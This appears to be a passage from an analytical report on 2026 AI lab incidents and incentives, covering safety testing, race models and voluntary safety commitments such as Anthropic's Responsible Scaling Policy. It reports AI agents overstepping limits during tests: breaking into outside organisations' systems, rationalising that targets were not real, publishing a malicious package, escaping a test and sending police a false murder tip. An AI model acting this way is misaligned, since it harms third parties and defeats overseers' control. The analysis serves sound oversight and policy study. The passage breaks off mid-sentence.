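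Some security specialists judged OpenAI harshly on the basis of its postmortem. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, who called the failure to add monitoring after the first discoveries "nothing short of negligence". Another specialist, Jessica Hebenstreit, welcomed the postmortem but said it showed many missing controls that could have prevented the break-in.

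### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. Neither company knew that the models had internet access. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

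In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic's staff found tests that the search had missed, including one that had led to a break-in in January. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In September, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. It had first described them as mainly operational failures, but it now thought that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had acted recklessly.

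Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the correct set-up of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to state what is off limits, and to monitor models as they work.

A second barrier can prevent many accidents, but it helps less if the first barrier's failure can also disable it. Suppose, using invented rates for illustration, that one barrier fails in 1 run out of 1,000. Over 141,000 runs, it will fail about 141 times. If a second barrier fails equally often and independently, the chance that both ever fail in the same run is only about 13%. But if 1 in 20 of the first barrier's failures also disables the second, both will fail together about seven times. Anthropic's search found six runs with a break-in, or about 1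 in 23,500, so even a low failure rate can produce several accidents when a company runs this many tests.

Other organisations had similar accidents. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Even a government inspector, the UK AI Security Institute, had such an accident. In its July test, an Anthropic model tried and failed to attack a real software project, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also tried to get into government websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. One of them had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

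### Do AI developers work under the right conditions?

Testing AI agents fits Perrow's description of a complex system fairly well, since agents that were supposed to work separately found unplanned ways to cooperate. It is less clear whether testing is also tightly coupled. Developers can stop a test at any moment without harming anyone, which gives them slack that reactor operators don't have. But they can't undo what an agent has already done outside the test. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package that was public for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

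A carrier crew knows within seconds whether a landing went wrong, whereas Anthropic took about three months to find the April break-in and about seven to find the January one. Feedback can be much faster when developers monitor their models as they run, as OpenAI did in the September incident.

The pauses of 2026 showed that both companies tolerated some delay. Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, before it knew of any break-in. It had been producing these environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. But OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. The new 30-minute rule moves OpenAI closer to the practice on aircraft carrier decks, where people stop first and investigate afterwards.

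AI developers lack the stable technology that the high-reliability organisations had. Aircraft carrier crews refined their routines over decades, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so even a well-managed developer can't build up comparable experience with any one model. New models can also do things that the old safeguards were not built for. Anthropic's checks before release did not show how badly its models would behave.

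Outside inspection has improved, though companies still decide how much of it to allow. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers can now see Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed the step, but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. METR wants investigators to trace the causes of incidents and judge whether a developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

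### Useful near misses or a system too complex to control?

An optimist about organisations would see 2026 as a year of survivable failures that developers learned from. OpenAI noticed the September escape much faster than the July break-in, and its disclosure of the break-in led Anthropic to search its own records within two days. These companies published their accidents within weeks or months of finding them, whereas Sagan had to search archives for accidents the military had kept quiet for decades. METR has treated even minor events this way. After thieves stole one of its access keys and attackers probed its systems, METR (2026) called the incidents near misses and spent more on security, although it believed no sensitive information had leaked.

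Optimists can also argue that the July break-in was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. People had seen the warning signs, and a suitable monitoring system already existed. Applying that system and passing on the warnings might well have prevented the break-in, and both are ordinary improvements for a company to make.

A pessimist would say that companies under this much strain will keep overlooking ordinary precautions. OpenAI's response in early July removed the symptoms and let the tests resume, which partly resembles NASA's acceptance of its damaged O-rings. But NASA's managers knew the history, while OpenAI's response leaders apparently lacked an essential part of it. Anthropic's case is closer to NASA's, since its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms and left the environments in use.

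Pessimists can also point out that discovery often depended on chance or on somebody else. In a letter to Amodei, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. He also complained that the company had not explained when staff must report incidents to its leaders. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes another gap in one of the company's automatic filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A pessimist would expect more gaps like these in places nobody has thought to check.

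The growing number of known incidents is weak evidence for either side, because the companies began looking much harder in July and would have found more even if their reliability had not changed. A better measure is how each new incident is discovered. If the companies' own monitoring catches most incidents within minutes, and the same kinds of failure stop recurring, the high-reliability school will have a good case. If new kinds of failure keep coming to light through victims and by chance, Perrow's view will look stronger. Even a good record would only partly reassure someone who expects much more capable models soon, because it would cover systems that developers no longer use.

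## What developers are rewarded for

An incentive is anything that makes an action more or less attractive to the person deciding, such as profit, fame or the fear of a lawsuit. The monitoring and outside inspections that AI developers added in 2026 take time and money, so how long they last will depend partly on incentives. Someone who trusts AI companies' intentions and competence can still be pessimistic if they think careful companies will lose to careless ones.

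People often run together three different claims about these incentives:

- Developers bear too little of the cost of a catastrophe, because most of it is an externality and falls on people who have no say in the decision.
- Competition makes caution expensive, because a developer that slows down may lose its place to a rival.
- Customers reward safety, because they prefer products that work reliably and do no harm.

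Any of these can be true without the others. A company with no competitors might still risk strangers' lives for profit. A developer that cared about everyone equally might still race if it thought a rival would do worse. Customers may pay well for safety they can see while ignoring flaws that could kill them.

### Who would bear the cost of extinction

Michael Aird used the externality argument against Shah's claim that fear of extinction would restrain everyone. He agreed that this fear would make countries and companies take fewer risks, but thought the effect would be much too small because each would suffer only part of the harm. He pointed out that even China and India would bear less than half of the harm to people alive now, and most countries less than 1%. If future generations also count, nearly all of the harm falls on people who don't exist yet and can't influence decisions. Aird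 concluded that unless decision-makers behave almost like impartial altruists, they will take some care to avoid extinction but far less than they should.

A company's share is smaller still, since one with 5,000 employees employs fewer than one in a million of the world's people. It also gets little of the benefit from preventing a catastrophe, because everyone survives whether or not they helped pay for prevention. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI could cause human extinction, quotes a 2007 paper by Matheny that calls extinction risks "market failures" for this reason.

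*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much consumption a benevolent planner would have everyone give up to remove a risk of extinction from AI. For some quite small risks, the amount is at least 10% every year. It rises if AI makes the economy grow faster, since there is then more to lose, and falls if the planner cares less about the future. A company that made a comparable sacrifice would pay the whole cost and receive a tiny part of the benefit.

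Shah accepted much of Aird's argument. He agreed that people would pay far less attention to extinction than they should, and said this was why he worked on alignment. But he replied that a risk can be much higher than it should be without being high. An altruist would presumably want the risk to be below 1%, so Shah's estimate of 10% already assumed a good deal of carelessness. The externality argument is a reason to expect too much risk, but it isn't enough to tell whether the risk is 10% or 90%.

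### How much risk a developer would accept

Suppose a developer can launch a system that will either work or cause a catastrophe. The developer gains B if it works and loses L in a catastrophe, which has probability p. Launching is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average, while holding back is worth zero. The developer does better on average by launching whenever p is below B / (B + L).

Let B be 1. A developer that counts only its own loss, which it puts at 9, will accept any risk below 10%. If the loss to society is 999 on the same scale, a developer that counted all of it would accept only risks below 0.1%. The developer and society would therefore disagree about every launch with a risk between 0.1% and 10%, even if they agreed about the facts.

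An optimist can object to these numbers. A loss of 9 means the developer values its own survival at only nine times the profit from one launch, which is surprisingly little. The calculation also counts everybody's losses but only the developer's gains. If a successful system were worth 100 to society, society should accept a risk of up to 100/1,099, or about 9%, which is close to the developer's own limit. So the externality makes developers reckless only if their share of the harm is smaller than their share of the benefit. A pessimist can answer that this is surely true of extinction, because the harm includes the loss of every later generation, and that 999 may be far too low.

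### When a rival would go first

Now suppose a rival will launch its own system if the developer holds back, and that system has a probability q of causing a catastrophe. If only the first system launched matters, so that a second adds no further danger, holding back gives the developer no gain and a chance q of losing L. The developer does better by launching when (1 − p) × B − p × L is greater than −q × L, or equivalently when p is below (B + qL) / (B + L).

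With q at 5% and L at 999, this limit is (1 + 49.95) / 1,000, or about 5.1%. Without the rival it was 0.1%, so even a developer that counts everyone's loss will now accept about fifty times as much risk. If the developer's own system has a 4% risk, launching it first reduces the danger to everyone from 5% to 4%, so the choice isn't selfish. But the rival may be reasoning in the same way, and both may run risks of several per cent when everyone would be safer if neither launched.

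A selfish developer with a loss of 9 would accept up to 14.5% in the same situation. Caring about everyone therefore lowers the risk a developer will accept, but not below the risk it believes its rival poses. This belief may be wrong. If the rival's true risk is 2% and the developer thinks it is 10%, the developer will accept up to about 10.1% and could raise the risk about fivefold while believing that it was helping.

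The result depends heavily on the assumption that only the first system matters. Suppose instead that the rival will launch in any case, that either system can cause the catastrophe, and that the developer keeps its gain only if neither does. Launching then adds a second risk to the rival's instead of replacing it, and the limit falls back to B / (B + L), or 0.1%. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with several companies releasing similar systems within months of each other, can therefore reject most of the argument for going first.

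Shah has argued that racing a little faster brings a developer a little more influence over the future and a little more risk of extinction. In his view, this is a bad trade for each competitor, so they should all settle on being careful. He said he would worry more if racing a little faster could bring a decisive advantage, or if some developers didn't believe in the danger.

Optimists can also dispute that the rival will go ahead no matter what anyone else does. It may hold back if others do, or a government may stop it. The developer may also have better options than launching today or never. For example, if its lead is long enough, it could spend another three months reducing p.

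### The race model

The calculation above treats each developer's risk as fixed, but real developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, models this choice as a race. The model works as follows.

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
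2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety makes no difference.
5. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

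The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and a slight cut in safety can decide the race, but when it is large, the most capable team will usually win anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The researchers thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

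Suppose one of these teams reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But its chance of causing a disaster if it wins also rises by ε, and it wins one time in n. The gain equals the expected loss when s = μ / (e × n). If μ / (e × n) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

For example, with μ = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams would choose complete safety, but five teams would each choose a safety of 2/5, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 2 under all three assumptions about information, calculated from the model's formulas.

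| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With the importance of capability at μ = 6 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%. This happens because only weak teams cut their safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

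In the model, information surprisingly makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. At maximum enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of just 0.3, because with any more, the second team would have reason to overtake it by being even less careful. That leader has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, whereas one that was ahead by 1 or more could be completely safe. Close races are therefore more dangerous, and teams that don't know the race is close have less reason to reduce their precautions.

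Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards kinds of AI where developers gain little from recklessness, and reducing enmity between developers by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They noted that secrecy about capabilities could sometimes help but would also make trust harder to build.

### How afraid of losing do the teams have to be?

Nobody can measure μ or e for the real industry, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. But applying the model to the earlier calculation helps the optimists' case. A developer with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9 would value a rival's safe success at 0.9 on the model's scale, so its enmity would be 0.1. If it counted society's loss of 999, its enmity would be 0.001.

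The chance of disaster depends heavily on e. With five teams, public capabilities and μ = 2, it is 67% when e is 1, about 12% when e is 0.1, and roughly 0.1% when e is 0.001. Shah's claim that extinction is much worse than losing a race amounts to saying that e is small. If he is right, and developers know it, the race model predicts far less danger than in its best-known results.

A pessimist has two good replies. First, a 12% chance of disaster is terrible, and it arises even among developers who think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad for them as a success would be good. Second, teams act on what they believe about the risk, but the model assumes that every team knows exactly how likely its system is to cause a disaster. It therefore leaves out founders who think the danger is imaginary, who may choose very low safety without any enmity.

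### Races with different rules

The race model's assumption that precautions always slow a team down may be wrong. A reader in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objected that teams will have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. If the first 0.6 of safety didn't slow a team down, because an AI without it would be too unreliable to be useful, no team would go below 0.6. With five teams, maximum enmity, μ = 2 and no information, this would reduce the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%.

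The advantage of being first may also be smaller than the model assumes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, applies the idea of a race to AI companies. It lists the usual advantages of going first, such as patents, scarce talent and customers who find it hard to switch. But companies that come later can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and learn what regulators will allow, and some business research finds that the advantages of coming later are often greater. If being first is worth little, companies have much less reason to sacrifice safety for it.

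Askell and colleagues also pointed out that the race may have no finish line. Companies might keep trying to stay ahead of one another, as they do in many industries. There would then be no single prize to tempt them into recklessness, as there is in the race model, but a company with a close competitor would still have a reason to hurry. A company with a large lead would have less reason, much like the leader in the race model when capabilities are public.

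More recently, Dasdan (2025) presented a much gloomier model in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, arguing that AI development meets five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy. There are many independent actors, each chooses between two options, and their choices harm others. Each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. No one can easily enforce an agreement to hold back. If all five conditions hold, the race gets worse than anyone wants.

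But optimists dispute the condition that racing always pays. It also fails in parts of the race model, where teams choose complete safety if skill matters enough. Dasdan wrote his preliminary working paper with the help of AI tools. He observed in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but within a year both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their most valuable work. The pauses were short, but they suggest that developers don't always prefer to race.

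### Why safety might pay

The optimists' case about incentives treats AI like other products. Askell and colleagues gave an early, systematic account of it, but doubted that these incentives were enough. The case starts with customers, who will avoid a product or pay less for it if they know it is unsafe. They can find this out before they buy or by seeing the product harm others. A company whose product injures people also gets a bad reputation, which reduces sales of its other products.

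The law adds to these pressures. Injured people can sue, and a series of accidents may lead regulators to impose burdensome rules on the whole industry. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has good reason to spend money on safety, even if its only goal is profit. In an ideal market, where companies and customers both knew exactly how much harm to expect, companies would spend the amount that was best for society.

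Real companies also have motives other than profit, since most of the people who run, fund and work for them would rather help others than hurt them. Askell and colleagues thought such motives would rarely push against safety. They analysed companies as purely profit-seeking because this was a kind of worst case, and they warned that treating companies this way could make them behave worse.

Optimists can also point to the drug industry. Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market first, yet they don't compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure together make safety failures expensive for these companies. On this view, society can prevent a race to the bottom by raising minimum safety standards. The example is less encouraging for anyone who expects AI companies to be safe without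 regulation, since regulators are responsible for much of the drug industry's safety.

Another reason for optimism is that safety work can make a model more useful, as Shah points out. A bank that uses an AI agent to process payments needs it to follow instructions, stay within its task and report its mistakes honestly. Safety researchers want the same qualities. If training that produced them in ordinary work also produced them in dangerous situations, product development would give a good deal of protection against catastrophe.

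### Which dangers customers would miss

This case is strongest for harms that are frequent, visible and small enough for a company to pay for. A chatbot that gives customers wrong refunds will do so every day, and the business using it will soon complain. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control could satisfy thousands of users before then. Its developer would have earned money from training it to be helpful, with no reward for finding the more serious flaw.

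Customers often can't judge the safety of complicated products. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software, and someone who buys access to an AI model is even less able to predict what the model will do. Often the developer can't predict this either, so an overconfident company may spend too little on safety without trying to deceive anyone. Customers could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but that doesn't help if the first serious accident is irreversible.

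The people harmed may not be customers. Askell and colleagues gave the example of software that courts use to predict whether an accused person will reoffend. Biased predictions hurt the accused, who didn't choose the software. Sometimes the customer wants the harmful use. A government that bought facial recognition software to suppress its critics would hardly pay extra for safeguards against doing so. Microsoft asked for regulation of this technology in 2018, and Askell and colleagues explained that without regulation or liability, a company might spend more on such safeguards than it gained from them.

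Liability also deters less as disasters become larger, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would leave society $8 billion better off on average. Insurance might cover some of the difference, but insurers' funds are limited too, and nobody could bring a lawsuit after human extinction.

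Market pressure also takes time, because customers have to notice a fault and courts and regulators have to respond to it. If AI advanced by a sudden leap, a company might gain an enormous advantage over its competitors before any of this could happen. Askell and colleagues therefore thought that liability and markets might do little for safety in that case, and that industry rules or international oversight set up beforehand might work better. They added that very fast but continuous progress could cause the same problem. So how far someone should trust the market to keep AI safe depends partly on how fast they expect AI to improve.

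### What caution cost in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 are a useful check on these ideas because the immediate victims were outside organisations, such as Hugging Face, that had not agreed to take part in the developers' tests. Users' chatbots kept working when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so if sales were the only incentive, OpenAI would have had little reason to spend much on a response.

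After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused training, added monitoring and moved engineers off product work. These were considerable setbacks, so the developers did bear some of the harm themselves. Why they responded this way is much less clear. The companies may have feared lawsuits, regulation or a loss of trust, or their leaders may have been shocked by what had happened. A pessimist who believes that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company can accept all of these explanations, since a break-in is small enough for a company to survive and learn from.

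The companies probably lost more time than sales by pausing. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running throughout, so it mainly delayed income from future models. A rival could have used those weeks to catch up, but two weeks is a small loss unless the race is extremely close. The pauses therefore show that developers will accept some loss for the sake of caution, but not what they would do if caution meant losing the lead permanently.

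OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is also difficult to interpret. Business customers would have their own reasons to avoid an agent with safety problems, so OpenAI could have delayed the release for fear of unhappy customers or for fear of a catastrophe. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal training and tests is easier to separate from customer demand, since customers never see it and the computing power could have gone into better products. If OpenAI keeps paying for the monitoring while competitors spend less, it will be doing so for some reason other than sales.

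## Whether companies keep voluntary safety promises

A public promise might lead a company to keep paying for precautions that its customers never see. If AI companies keep such promises even when this becomes expensive, governments and rivals can rely on them, and there is less need for laws. If they don't, outsiders can learn from a promise only what the company intends at the moment.

### Four tests of a promise

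A promise is more likely to change what a company does if it passes four tests:

- It is specific enough for two fair-minded people to agree on whether the company has kept it.
- It costs something to keep, so the company has to do something it would not have done anyway.
- Outsiders can see whether the company is keeping it.
- Breaking it has a price, such as a fine, lost sales or the departure of staff.

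In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. One was to "generally" empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, protect children and manage risks. Nobody could say exactly what would break this promise. A company with one privacy researcher could claim to be advancing privacy, so it could keep the promise while spending almost nothing. Outsiders can't check whether companies are keeping such a vague promise, and a company that did very little would face no penalty.

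Anthropic set itself a much more precise goal in February 2026. By 1 January 2027, it would have an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, in this case those against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after building an automated system and comparing it with almost five months of bounty results.

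Meeting this goal took real research, but Anthropic didn't have to hold back a product to do it. Outsiders know the result only from Anthropic's own comparison. Even a promise this precise can have little force. Anthropic (2026) describes such targets as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing the deadline would have been embarrassing but little more.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

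Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best option when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a company promises to stop training if it can't secure its models. The promise helps the company straight away, because safety-minded researchers join and lawmakers see less need to step in. By the time the company has to stop, it has already had many of these benefits but has not yet taken the losses from stopping.

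Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing would do a company 3 units of harm if it were well ahead of its rivals and 10 if a rival had caught up, while breaking its promise to pause would do 5 through lost trust. When the company makes the promise, it thinks it has a 90% chance of being ahead. The expected harm from keeping its word is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7, which is less than 5, so it sincerely intends to pause if necessary. If a rival then catches up, pausing does 10 units of harm and breaking the promise still does 5, so the company does better by breaking a promise it meant to keep.

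Even a company that cares only about safety can have a reason to continue if it believes that stopping would let a less careful rival take the lead.

A law could solve the problem by raising the penalty for breaking the promise above 10. Binding the rival too might solve it, since the company would then lose much less by pausing. A company acting alone can make its promise more believable by limiting it to cases where it is ahead, but the promise then no longer covers close races, where companies have the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

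### Scores for the White House commitments

Fifteen companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

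The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other results, because with eleven companies at zero and none above two-thirds, the average can't exceed about 21%.

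The promises that were easiest to keep often helped sales or required nothing new. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is useful advertising. Fourteen received full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them received those scores automatically because they made no models that generate either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

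A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish information, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Wang and colleagues could not observe the companies' internal practices or tell whether those that scored well would have done the same without making any promises. Their generous scoring also hides some failures. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

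At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies made further commitments, mainly to adopt frameworks for managing severe risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with such frameworks. But this count can't show whether companies follow their frameworks, or whether they will keep the demanding parts when those parts begin to matter. Anthropic's framework is the oldest and gives the best evidence on both points.

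### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before going further. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but leaving ASL-4 and above for later.

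Anthropic said that if the safeguards were not ready in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's promise was much stronger than most of those made to the White House. It was fairly specific about the next level of danger, and Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading companies by keeping it. However, the company's own staff largely decided whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger the promise, and the company could rewrite the policy at any time.

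The policy also had an exception, which Anthropic later broadened. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it could consider weaker safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government for regulation.

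In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest models added little to the risk of chemical and biological weapons, so it introduced ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company's Responsible Scaling Policy with making its models harder to jailbreak for help with such weapons. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral source, but he says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

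### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. It still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do. The old policy had also required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by states at higher levels of capability, but the new one makes this a recommendation for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did less, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

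One of Anthropic's reasons was that the danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the unclear evidence persuaded few of them.

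Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the higher standards. It cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be helping by then, but they had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Competition was another reason. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This closely fits the description of time inconsistency, since the pledge became less attractive as the disadvantages of stopping grew.

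Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives more weight to flaws in the original design. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered an extremely expensive requirement or a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that it hadn't. He also thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 goals had motivated people, but the ASL-4 goals were so daunting and abstract that staff lost their sense of urgency. He says that when he worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, a substantial voluntary pause was not one of his core goals. He wanted to push companies towards better safeguards, try out rules that governments could adopt, and build agreement about the risks.

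In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports cover some models it uses only internally, and outside experts must review the reports in certain cases. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but became more positive because they valued this transparency and preferred honesty to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports.

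### The critics' answer

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it was better for Anthropic to abandon the pledge openly than to break it quietly later. But he thought Anthropic had broken a promise that others had relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In his view, having a good reason to break a promise doesn't free anyone from the consequences.

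Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic had promised. The policy had always allowed for revisions, and Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated it as "binding ourselves to the mast", though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them that way. He also pointed to an old argument in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, dismissed a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause.

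Hubinger answered that he had only said, correctly, that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka thought this missed the point, since a company that can change its commitment at any time hasn't committed to pausing. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said people had chosen careers partly because of the pledge. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

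Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the pledge. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should never have published it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, said he had never believed in the policy and so did not feel betrayed.

Mowshowitz wrote that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Its six-week delay in November 2026 is a weak test of this, because investors apparently did not think the delay would hurt the company much. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Still, Anthropic chose to delay after withdrawing its pledge to pause, so withdrawing a promise doesn't mean a company has stopped being careful.

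### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer.

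OpenAI's exception was in some ways narrower than the one in Anthropic's version 2. It applied only once a rival had released a system, while Anthropic's applied even if a rival was only close to a threshold. OpenAI also had to stay above its rival's standard, whereas Anthropic's main obligations were to admit the danger and ask for regulation. But each company would judge for itself whether the conditions held.

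Staying above a rival's standard gives limited protection if the rival is very careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on some scale and a rival releases a comparable system with safeguards that score 20. OpenAI could then drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival, provided it judged that the drop added little to the overall risk. That judgment is easier to defend when the rival is less careful, because the rival's system already causes most of the danger.

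### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and releases leading models agreed to set up four layers of control:

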